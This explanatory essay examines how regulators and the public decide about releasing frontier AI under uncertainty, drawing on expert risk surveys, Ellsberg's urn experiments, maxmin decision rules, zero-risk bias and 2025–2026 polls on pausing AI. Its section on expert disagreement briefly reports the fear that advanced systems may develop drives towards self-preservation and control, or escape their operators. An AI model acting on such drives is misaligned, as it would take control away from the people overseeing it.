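# Removing Doubt or Living with Uncertainty: How the Public and Policymakers Respond to Powerful AI

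## What does it mean to remove doubt about a technology, or to live with it?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and nobody can yet say how dangerous they are or will become. People who agree on that still disagree about what to do. Some want developers to hold back until the doubt is gone. Others would go ahead with incomplete knowledge, or allow it, and make corrections later. People had the same two attitudes toward earlier technologies. But "removing doubt" and "living with it" can each mean several different things, and a single decision is enough to show the differences.

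Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to allow the release of a new frontier system. Her two advisers are competent and have read the same test results. One puts the chance that the release leads to a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the other puts it at 1 in 10.

This regulator is fictional, but real experts disagree at least as widely as her advisers. In a 2023 survey reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe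 by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptics, who were mainly "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

Regulators could plausibly face such a decision. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The catastrophe estimates cited above are all for AI as a whole over many years. A regulator judging a single system would have even less evidence.

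Suppose she thinks releasing a dangerous system would be 100 times as bad as halting a harmless one. If p is the chance of catastrophe, the expected harm is 100p if she releases the system and 1 − p if she halts it, so she should release it only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. One adviser's estimate is well below that threshold and the other's is well above it, so their disagreement affects her decision. Averaging the estimates doesn't resolve this, because the answer depends on which average she uses. The ordinary average is about 5%, which favors a halt, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%, which makes the choice a toss-up. The choice of average also matters in the researchers' survey, where the median reply was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

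### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), used "risk" for cases where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with a die, or from records, as with fires in insured buildings. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is nearly unique. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to expand his factory. The manufacturer estimates how the expansion will turn out and how far he can trust that estimate, but he has no record of similar cases to check either judgment against.

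The regulator is in the same position as the manufacturer. The "1 in 10" is one adviser's opinion, and her other adviser has a different one, even though the figure looks like the known odds of a die roll.

Ignorance goes further than uncertainty. Her advisers disagree about the odds of disasters they can describe, such as a system escaping its operators' control, but they give no odds for a kind of failure that neither has thought of. Knight allowed for this too, almost as an afterthought, when he mentioned events so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call the failure to foresee them an error of judgment.

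Real cases differ by degree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts. Their typical rating of expected harm was "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. Some harms, such as cybercrime, have precedents that give forecasters a rough guide. The FBI counted $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. But forecasters have no past cases to work from when estimating the risk of losing control over a superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks).

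Knight himself thought that the distinction makes no difference to how a person acts in a single isolated case, because he turns his opinion into odds and regards them as he would any other odds. That approach may suit someone placing a single bet, but it is less suitable for a public office that can wait, ask for tests or attach conditions, because study can improve an opinion in a way that it can't improve the odds of a fair die.

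### Why the advisers disagree

Some of the spread in experts' estimates of the probability of "doom" comes from imprecision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no time frame, and that one may use "doom" to mean extinction while another uses it to mean permanent disempowerment. But experts still disagree a lot when they all answer the same question.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) analysed 111 responses to a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and believed that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Those in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems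 to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. If the regulator's advisers differ in this way, some are reading the same test results as evidence about a tool and others as evidence about an agent.

Field also found that the least worried respondents tended to know the least about safety research. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity. That may be right, but worried people also have more reason to read the literature, and reading a short passage on AI risk during the survey hardly changed respondents' views. The sample was also small. The response rate was about 10%, people already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, and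 only 87 respondents reached the final third of the questions. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, roughly ten people, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments guests made about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements (those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others) concerned causes or forecasts, while 19% concerned present facts and 11% concerned values. The arguments came from one podcast and were sorted by machine, and speakers often leave their values unstated, although the method tries to infer what they leave out. Still, the results fit Field's picture, in which people disagree far more about what AI is and where it is going than about whether extinction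 would be bad.

The regulator would still face uncertainty after finding out which adviser to believe. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up roughly half of the variation in their forecasts about AI, across all kinds of questions. The other half was each expert's own uncertainty.

### Three ways of removing the doubt

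Of the ways to remove doubt about a technology, only learning more adds to what anybody knows. A regulator can order tests, or wait until someone can explain why the system behaves as it does. Knight listed both better prediction and control of the future among the ways people reduce uncertainty, and a more reliable off switch reduces doubt through control. Koçak and colleagues argue that evidence can narrow disputes over forecasts, and that research and critical tests can narrow disputes over causes, whereas disputes over definitions and values call for translation or bargaining. By their count, most of the disagreement over existential risk is of a kind that evidence could reduce, though it is unclear how soon. They also note that months of structured exchange between small groups of opposing experts had produced little convergence. Some of the evidence, such as whether humanity can recover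 from losing control of an AI, might arrive only if that happens.

A second way is to forbid the release. Knight also listed this approach, in which people choose activities that involve little uncertainty and avoid the rest. If the system is never released, nobody needs to know what it would have done, but other questions arise. The regulator will not find out what the public has lost, and she may not know whether a company she cannot regulate will release something similar next month.

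She can also declare the matter settled. Knight saw how easily people do this. He wrote that a mere hunch may pass for "an unquestionable verity", and that a man who has weighed his chances carefully may treat the outcome as certain once he has decided. An official closes the question without justification if she announces that a system is safe because tests found no problems, or that disaster is now inevitable.

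An extreme estimate is not necessarily overconfident. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Both have arguments. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, objects to confidence that the arguments don't support. He thinks it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, and equally irresponsible to predict with full confidence that it will surpass mathematicians within a few years. He argues that nobody has shown a machine that keeps improving itself without human help. That is a reason to doubt one route to disaster, but it would not show that the system in front of the regulator is safe, since a system can do harm without improving itself.

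Asking language models about the danger is a newer way to get an unwarranted answer. Kauk put the researchers' survey question to 241 models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This narrower range doesn't reflect any new knowledge about the danger. Kauk warns that the models probably echo their training data, including published expert polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

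### Two ways of living with it

People who say that they can live with uncertainty sometimes mean that they will carry on as if they had no doubts. The regulator approves the release, files both advisers' reports and does not look at them again. She may well admit that she is unsure, but her uncertainty has no effect on what she does.

Or they mean that they will act on partial knowledge, as Knight thought people ordinarily do, and choose measures they can revise. She might allow 500 vetted users for six months, require the company to report failures, and state in advance which findings would lead her to widen or withdraw access. A six-month halt with a list of tests to run is also a way of living with uncertainty, but a halt with no end date and no conditions is a ban. So whether she allowed or halted the system doesn't by itself show which attitude she has taken.

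Revisable measures work only if somebody notices the error in time and can undo it. A company can close a user's account, but it cannot recall a model whose files people have already downloaded. Experts also disagree about whether mistakes with AI will be recoverable. In the podcast material that Koçak and colleagues analysed, LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough, while Yampolskiy argues that existential risks allow no second chance. When a system might do irreversible harm, "try it and adjust" is not a fair compromise between the two advisers, because it assumes, as the optimist does, that mistakes can be corrected.

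### Who has to prove what

The regulator must eventually decide with the evidence she has, and her decision will depend a good deal on rules she may never have consciously chosen. The burden of proof determines who has to make the case, those who say the system is safe or those who say it is dangerous. The standard of proof determines how strong that case must be. In what follows, her evidence stays the same (one adviser estimates 1 in 1,000, the other 1 in 10), and her limit stays at 1%.

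| Who must make the case | What they must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Both advisers put the chance below 1% | Halt |
| The objectors | Both advisers put the chance above 1% | Release |
| The objectors | At least one adviser puts the chance above 1% | Halt |
| The developer | At least one adviser puts the chance below 1% | Release |

In the top two rows, the test results and both advisers' views are the same, but the system is released in one case and stays in the lab in the other because the burden of proof has passed from one side to the other. In the lower rows, a weaker standard of proof reverses both outcomes. Saying "the burden should be on the developers" therefore settles less than it seems to unless we also say what would meet that burden. The burden also affects the outcome only when the evidence is mixed. If both advisers said 1 in 1,000, every row would end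 in release.

A decision about a technology can err by restricting something safe (a false alarm) or by allowing something harmful (a missed danger). Field uses both errors to explain why expert disagreement matters, since scepticism about AI safety could prove catastrophic and undue alarm could lead to missed opportunities. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms, and shifting it back does the reverse. Only better evidence can reduce both at once, but waiting for it is also risky, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". The precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require protection before anyone has proved the harm, leans towards accepting false alarms.

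How many false alarms to accept depends on the stakes. The regulator who counts a missed danger as 100 times worse than a false alarm is in effect willing to accept up to 100 false alarms to avoid one missed danger. Someone who cares more about the diseases the system might help to cure would choose a smaller number, and the advisers' expertise in AI gives them no special authority over that choice. Missed dangers may become obvious, but false alarms mostly go unnoticed because a system that never leaves the lab has no chance to prove harmless. A regulator reviewing her record will therefore find it much easier to count missed dangers than false alarms.

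## How do people react when the odds are unknown?

Most people prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. It supports caution only in some situations, so the wide disagreement among the regulator's advisers is not always a reason to hold off. It is also easy to confuse with other reactions to danger, such as dread or a preference for certainty.

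### Two urns, then one

The standard demonstration of how people react to unknown odds comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) by Daniel Ellsberg, a decision theorist and military analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers.

The simpler version has two urns of 100 balls. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You name a colour, draw a ball from the urn you prefer, and win $100 if the colours match. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the known urn. If you prefer the known urn when betting on red, you seem to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the other one. If you also prefer it when betting on black, you seem to think the same about black. These beliefs can't both be true, because the chances of red and black must add up to 100%.

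The other version has a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Each of the four possible bets pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically choose A over B, and D over C. If b is the probability of black and y is the probability of yellow, choosing A over B implies that 1/3 is greater than b. Choosing D over C implies that b + y is greater than 1/3 + y. The y cancels, so b must be greater than 1/3. No value of b satisfies both conditions.

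These choices break the "sure-thing principle", a rule central to the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two options pay the same in some circumstance, that circumstance should not affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, while C and D both pay $100. If the ball is any other color, C pays the same as A, and D pays the same as B, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

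Ellsberg described the behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He suggested that people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, without actually expecting the worst.

### Judging by the worst case

In 1989 two economists, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave an exact rule that produces this pattern. A person who follows it doesn't settle on one probability. She keeps a set C of all the probabilities she considers plausible, works out the expected utility of an option f under each of them, and judges the option by the lowest result:

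V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)]

She then picks the option with the highest V. In the 90-ball urn the worst-case chances are 1/3 for A, zero for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so she chooses A over B and D over C, as people do.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. Most are standard. For example, someone who prefers f to g and g to h must also prefer f to h. One condition, specific to uncertainty, is that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, because each may do well where the other does badly.

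With losses, the worst case is the highest expected loss. A known 10% chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 10. If the chance is instead somewhere between 0 and 20%, the worst-case expected loss is 20. If you follow the worst-case rule, you would choose the known 10% chance over the unknown one, and would even choose a known 19% chance.

Suppose the alternative is uncertain too, with a chance of loss somewhere between 5 and 25%. Under the rule, you treat that option as a 25% chance of loss and the 0 to 20% option as a 20% chance, so you now take the gamble you rejected before, even though your attitude to ambiguity is the same.

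Ambiguity aversion leads people to prefer whichever option has the least bad worst case. That may be the new technology, so ambiguity aversion does not by itself make people cautious. For a patient with a poorly understood disease, an untested drug may have a better worst case than going without it.

The same thing can happen to the regulator. With her weighting of 100 to 1, the worst case for a release is the second adviser's 1 in 10, which gives an expected harm of 10. The expected harm of halting the system is at most about 1, so under the worst-case rule she halts it. But suppose a halt would prompt a foreign company to release a rival system it would otherwise have withheld, and the chance of catastrophe from the rival is anywhere between 0 and 15%. The worst case for halting is then about 16, so under the same rule she releases the system. Two people who both hate unknown odds can therefore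 disagree about AI because one sees a halt as keeping things as they are and the other sees it as leaving the decision to someone else.

The rule also uses only the bad end of the range. Someone following it would choose a chance of loss between 14 and 16% over one between 0 and 20%, even though the second range has a lower midpoint (10% rather than 15%). The result also depends heavily on which estimates are included. If a third adviser says 50%, the regulator's worst case for a release jumps from 10% to 50%, whatever the first two think. Whoever decides which advisers are credible would therefore largely control the decision.

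A milder rule, closer to Ellsberg's description, takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case. For the 0 to 20% gamble, your best estimate might be 10%. If you give that estimate three-quarters of the weight and the worst case one-quarter, you treat the chance as 12.5% instead of 20%. You would still pay to know the odds, but much less.

### Paying extra to reach zero

People also put a special value on certainty even when the odds are known. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this "certainty effect" in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked people to choose between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of respondents took the sure amount. When they divided both chances by four, to a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the larger prize. This change should make no difference to someone who maximises expected utility,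 but it meant the smaller prize was no longer certain.

When the outcome is a harm, the equivalent is paying extra to bring a risk down to zero. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, measured this with shoppers in Greensboro, North Carolina. Interviewers showed them a fictitious insecticide at $10 a bottle and told them that it caused 15 inhalation poisonings and 15 skin poisonings for every 10,000 bottles. They then asked how much more the shoppers would pay for safer versions. Among the 672 who had no children under five, the average answers imply these prices for successive cuts of equal size:

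| Cut in each type of poisoning, per 10,000 bottles | Extra payment per bottle |
|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 |

Standard economic theory predicts that each cut will be worth a little less than the one before. That holds for the middle cut, but people would pay about seven times as much for the last one. A few extreme answers don't explain this average, since 65% of these shoppers valued the last cut above the middle one and only 6% did the reverse. Parents of young children, who considered child poisonings instead of skin poisonings, would pay $0.54 for the middle cut and $5.71 for the last.

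Viscusi and colleagues offer three explanations. Eliminating a risk also removes the worry and bother of thinking about it, which is a real benefit. People may overestimate small risks, and therefore the benefit of eliminating them. Or, as in prospect theory, they may give small probabilities too much weight but give zero no weight. Only the last two explanations involve something like a mistake, and the survey can't separate them from the first. The purchases were also hypothetical, so the pattern is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

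The shoppers reacted even more strongly when the risk went up. When the interviewers asked about a version with 16 poisonings of each type instead of 15, 77% of the insecticide users without young children said they would not buy it at any discount, even though they had been willing to use a product with a risk of 15. This matters for any new technology, because people judge its risks as additions to the ones they already live with.

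A private buyer who pays extra to eliminate a risk entirely spends her own money, but the same preference in public policy can lead to more deaths. In *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, company executives, environmentalists, economists and waste-policy experts in the United States. One question described two leaking landfills, one causing 8 cancers a year in a city of 2 million and the other causing 4 a year in a city of 1 million. Money was limited, and respondents ranked three plans. Half of the respondents saw the version below.

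| Plan | Cancers left, larger city | Cancers left, smaller city | Cancers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly clean both sites | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Fully clean the smaller city's site | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city's site | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The plan that clears one site completely prevents one cancer fewer than either of the others, so it ranks last by cancers prevented. But 42% of respondents did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it first. This is zero-risk bias, a preference for eliminating one small risk completely over a larger reduction in total risk. Concern for fairness doesn't explain it, because this plan leaves the most unequal risks per person, with 3.5 cancers per million people in one city and none in the other.

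The other half of the sample saw a version in which all three plans prevented 6 cancers, and 18% preferred the plan with the complete clean-up. This is weaker evidence of bias, because choosing that plan didn't mean preventing fewer cancers.

Baron and colleagues found the bias most often among legislators, judges and environmentalists, and least often among economists and experts. However, only 9% of the questionnaires sent to legislators came back, and staff may have filled in some of those. The researchers call conclusions about bias from a postal survey tentative. They suggest the bias may help explain why American law required complete clean-ups at toxic sites.

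These studies stated every risk as an exact number, so they measure how people respond to certainty, not to ambiguity. More testing of AI can make unknown odds better known, which would satisfy someone averse to ambiguity even if the risk turned out to be 2%, but not someone who wants zero risk. Both might say yes when a survey asks whether developers should wait until AI is "proven safe", so a yes doesn't show which of the two a respondent wants.

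### When people prefer the unknown

Ambiguity aversion is common, but it reverses in some conditions. Experimenters find it most reliably for fairly likely gains and unlikely losses. When gains are unlikely or losses are likely, people often prefer unknown odds. For example, someone with a known 5% chance of winning a prize may prefer an urn whose odds might be better, since she has little to lose. Someone facing a known 90% chance of a loss may also prefer unknown odds, because the chance of losing might be lower.

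The worst-case rule can't produce this behaviour, because it always lowers the value of an ambiguous option. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a more flexible rule, in which a person averages the best and worst cases, weighted by how optimistic she is. If she gives the best case 70% of the weight, the gamble with a 0 to 20% chance of losing 100 counts as a loss of 6. She therefore prefers it to a known 10% chance of losing 100, which counts as a loss of 10.

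Many arguments about AI pair an unlikely loss (a catastrophe) with an unlikely gain (say, a cure for a disease with no effective treatment). If the laboratory pattern carries over, a person could dislike the uncertainty about the catastrophe and enjoy the uncertainty about the cure. Her view of the technology would then depend a good deal on which one she was thinking about. This is an extrapolation from small bets and would need testing.

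Craig Fox and Tversky found another limit in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995). They asked students how much they would pay for a bet with a $100 prize on a ball drawn from an urn with known or unknown odds. Students who priced both bets side by side offered about $24 for the one with known odds and $15 for the other. When separate groups each priced one bet, both groups offered about $18. On Fox and Tversky's account, people dislike unknown odds only when a comparison with a clearer bet or a better-informed person makes them feel ignorant. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin later repeated the comparison and found that the gap shrank but didn't disappear when people saw one urn at a time.

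The regulator might therefore react differently to the same report depending on what else she is reviewing. If the report puts the risk somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, that range might not stand out on its own, but she would notice how little is known about the risk if she read the report alongside an application for an aircraft part with forty years of failure records.

How much aversion experimenters find also depends on how they measure it. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with 10 red balls and 20 that were black or white, and looked for the known odds at which people became indifferent between a risky bet and an ambiguous one. Ambiguity aversion appeared "only as a secondary phenomenon". Their subjects came closer to treating the unknown colours as equally likely, as expected utility theory would usually recommend.

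### Dread and the unknown

Outside the laboratory, people rarely respond to odds alone. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on this in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear weapons, on characteristics such as how new or controllable they were. They found two main groups of characteristics whose ratings rose and fell together.

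Slovic called one of the two factors "dread". Hazards score high on it if people see them as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears the risk. They score high on the other, "unknown", if they are new, hard to observe, delayed in their effects or poorly understood by scientists. Nuclear power scored high on both factors, caffeine only on "unknown", and handguns only on "dread".

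"Unknown" in this sense overlaps with ambiguity but is broader, since a hazard can have well-measured odds and still be invisible and slow to cause harm. Dread best predicted how risky laypeople thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely. When researchers asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, a group of students and a group from the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

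If that holds for AI, learning the odds might calm people less than a theory of ambiguity aversion would predict. A person who dreads losing control of a powerful system may still dread it after learning that the chance is exactly 3%. But Slovic's dimensions describe differences between hazards, mostly averaged over fairly small groups of Americans, so they don't show that lowering a hazard's dread score would make any particular person accept it.

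### Climate negotiators and unknown odds

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), Berger and Bosetti tested whether unknown odds bother officials less than they bother students. One might expect this because officials decide on behalf of other people and often work with disputed evidence. At the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015, they interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries. Of these, 43 were climate negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or research. Each person could bet on a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, bet on a ball from another urn, or say that the choice made no difference. A correct bet paid €50, though only one in every 50 respondents played for real money.

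One alternative was the usual urn with 100 balls in an unknown mix. In another, a coin toss decided whether all the balls were red or all were black, so the chance of winning was exactly 50%. The last urn resembled the regulator's problem. Its contents were unknown, but two experts with excellent track records had assessed it. One said every ball was red, and the other said every ball was black.

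| Alternative to the 50:50 urn | Policymakers who preferred the 50:50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the alternative | Students who preferred the 50:50 urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown mix | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 70% |
| Two experts who disagree | 51% | 29% | 20% | 62% |
| Coin toss decides the colour | 30% | 51% | 19% | 17% |

The 189 students, from Bocconi University in Milan, made the same choices in a laboratory. The policymakers were somewhat less averse to ambiguity than the students, but a majority still avoided the unknown mix. About half ignored the fact that two experts who contradict each other completely leave a bettor with even odds. Those who disliked the experts' urn were mostly the same people who disliked the unknown mix.

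The coin-toss urn tests whether people avoid ambiguity because they can't calculate the odds. Of the 58 policymakers who were not indifferent to the unknown mix, 24 were indifferent to the coin toss, so they evidently saw that it gave a 50% chance. Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion need not come from poor arithmetic and may reflect a real preference about unknown probabilities. A separate measure of numerical skill supports this conclusion, since more skilled respondents handled the coin toss better but were no more neutral about ambiguity.

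Their evidence is weaker, however, for the negotiators, who have the most power. Among the delegates who reacted to ambiguity, 17 of the 28 non-negotiators were indifferent to the coin toss, compared with only 7 of the 30 negotiators. For most of the negotiators, then, the two-stage structure of the problem may have put them off, rather than the missing odds. The participants were also volunteers betting on a personal gain, so a negotiator's choices over €50 may be a poor guide to her choices over a treaty.

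Berger and Bosetti point out that taking ambiguity aversion into account would justify larger cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. In the climate models they cite, the uncertainty is about how badly the climate will respond, and cutting emissions reduces everyone's exposure to it. A person who sees AI as an uncertain danger, and a world that restricts it as familiar, would draw the same conclusion about restricting AI. That conclusion doesn't follow for someone who expects the restriction itself to have unpredictable effects.

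### An error or a defensible attitude?

At least some ambiguity aversion looks like a mistake. In one gamble, you draw a ball from an urn, put it back, draw again, and win if the two colours match. With 50 red and 50 black balls, your chance of winning is 50%. If the mix is unknown and a share r of the balls is red, your chance is r² + (1 − r)², which is never below 50% and rises to 100% if all the balls are the same colour. When experimenters offered this gamble for small cash prizes, people often avoided the unknown urn, and misunderstanding didn't explain all of it. The worst-case rule doesn't justify this choice, because even in the worst case the unknown urn gives the same 50% chance as the known one.

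The original two-urn choice is harder to judge. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that anyone can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin and betting on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. If the share of red balls is r, your chance of winning is half of r plus half of 1 − r, which is 50% for every r. So there is no reason to pay extra for the known urn. This is a good argument about urns, but it depends on being able to bet on either colour. The regulator can't hedge this way, because a catastrophe would be a loss however the coin landed.

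A deeper objection is that ambiguity-averse people may refuse free information. With the 90-ball urn from earlier, you might hold bet D, which wins on black or yellow and has a known chance of 2/3. After the draw, someone offers to tell you whether the ball is yellow and to let you swap D for C, which wins on red or yellow.

If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, D wins only on black and C wins only on red. There are 30 red balls and anywhere from 0 to 60 black ones, so the chance of black is now between 0 and 2/3 and red between 1/3 and 1. Judging by the worst case, you swap to C. So you end up with C's winnings whatever you hear, even though you thought C was worse than D at the start. If you foresee this, you'll ask not to be told whether the ball is yellow. A regulator who reasoned in the same way might turn down a free safety test, even though this attitude begins with a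 dislike of not knowing.

Berger and Bosetti cite Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein as critics who make this kind of objection. A defender can reply that you should commit to D in advance and then listen to whatever anyone tells you. That works if you can make the commitment binding, but public bodies often can't stop their successors from reconsidering.

The main defence starts from Savage's own view of his axioms as maxims that a person should test against her considered judgement. Ellsberg accepted that test, and argued that many reasonable people fail to endorse the axioms in ambiguous situations even after thinking it over. He reported that Savage had been among those whose choices broke the axioms. Later defenders, including Gilboa, argue that such people can calculate probabilities but decline to use a single one because they don't have the information to support it.

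Gilboa and his co-authors also call a choice objectively rational if you can convince others that you are right to make it, and subjectively rational if others can't convince you that you are wrong. The regulator can't meet the objective standard, because her advisers' estimates support opposite decisions. She can meet the subjective standard by halting the release based on the worst case, since nobody can prove to her that the more worried adviser should count for less. But a colleague who gave that adviser less weight and approved the release could meet the subjective standard too.

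## Do people want AI held back until it is shown to be safe?

In polls from 2025 and 2026, majorities of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that a slowdown would be good. Fewer wanted developers to prove that the most powerful systems are safe before building them, and fewer still wanted those systems never to be built. News reports often treat these views as the same. They are easier to confuse because polls have found the same figure, 64%, for three different groups: US adults who want superhuman AI either never built or built only after proof that it is safe, those who support an immediate pause, and those who think AI is developing too fast.

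The first two figures come from one survey, which a polling firm ran for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a race to build superhuman AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) contains the detailed results, and *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) contains the headline claims. The third figure comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and is reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

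Three more polls came out in September 2026, when leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. CBS News reported one in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Straits Times reported another, by Reuters and Ipsos, in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Politico commissioned the third from the pollster Public First, which surveyed people in the US, Canada, the UK, France, Spain and Germany. A Ukrainian article, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), gives the most precise figures for that poll.

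| Poll | Date and sample | What respondents judged | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025; 2,000 US adults | How to develop superhuman AI | Never, 30%; only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe, 34%; "ambiguous", 16%; through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, 16% |
| Same survey | Same | How to develop expert-level AI | Never, 17%; only after confirming control and safety, 40%; "ambiguous", 22%; normal processes or as quickly as possible, 17% |
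| Same survey | Same | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Support, 64% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 Sept 2026; over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause, because AI is good enough already and a pause would reduce risks, or continue, for significant benefits | Pause, 45–51%; continue, 31–40% |
| CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026; 2,051 US adults | What should happen to AI development | Most would slow it; very few would stop it completely |
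| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 Sept 2026; 1,277 US adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | Good, 55%; bad, 13%; unsure or no answer, 32% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 Sept 2026; 2,140 US adults | The pace of AI development in the US | Too fast, 64%; about right, 27%; too slow, 8% |

In the first survey, "expert-level" AI means AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks and pursues complex goals on its own. "Superhuman" AI means roughly the same as superintelligence.

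### Four different wishes

The smallest group in favour of restraint wants nobody to build the technology at all, and its size depends on the kind of AI. Three in ten respondents rejected superhuman AI outright, and about one in six rejected expert-level AI. Hardly anyone wanted a complete stop when CBS News asked about AI development in general. These results are compatible, since a person can be happy for companies to improve today's chatbots and still want them never to build superhuman AI.

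A second group would allow the technology once it is proven safe. This was the largest group on both questions, at 34% for superhuman AI and 40% for expert-level AI.

Some people want AI to slow down, which is easy to confuse with wanting proof that it is safe. Suppose a laboratory finishes a powerful system next month and convinces everyone that it is safe. A person who wanted proof has no reason left to object, but a person who wanted a slower pace may object as strongly as before. If the laboratory instead takes ten years and still can't say whether the system is safe, only the person who wanted a slower pace has what she asked for.

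People may want AI to slow down because they fear losing their jobs, even if tests show it is safe. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch says his main concern is that self-driving trucks will take jobs, including his own. Proof that those trucks are safe would make such losses more likely.

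Finally, some people want AI development to continue. Only 13% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said a slowdown would be bad, but 31 to 40% in each of the six countries in Politico's poll chose to continue development, and 35% in an AP-NORC poll thought the pace was about right or too slow. The 13% figure therefore probably leaves out many people who have no strong objection to a slowdown but would not choose one over the benefits of continuing.

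The Future of Life Institute's 64% for superhuman AI combines the first two groups. It is a fair count of people who reject building it under present conditions, but it overstates how many want proof first, because almost half of them said "never" and proof might not change their minds.

Politico's "pause" is even less specific, because respondents who chose it could not say when it should end. People who want a ban, a year of testing or just a short break could all have chosen it. The Ukrainian article's headline translates roughly as "People want to slow down the development of AI", although respondents were choosing between pausing and continuing.

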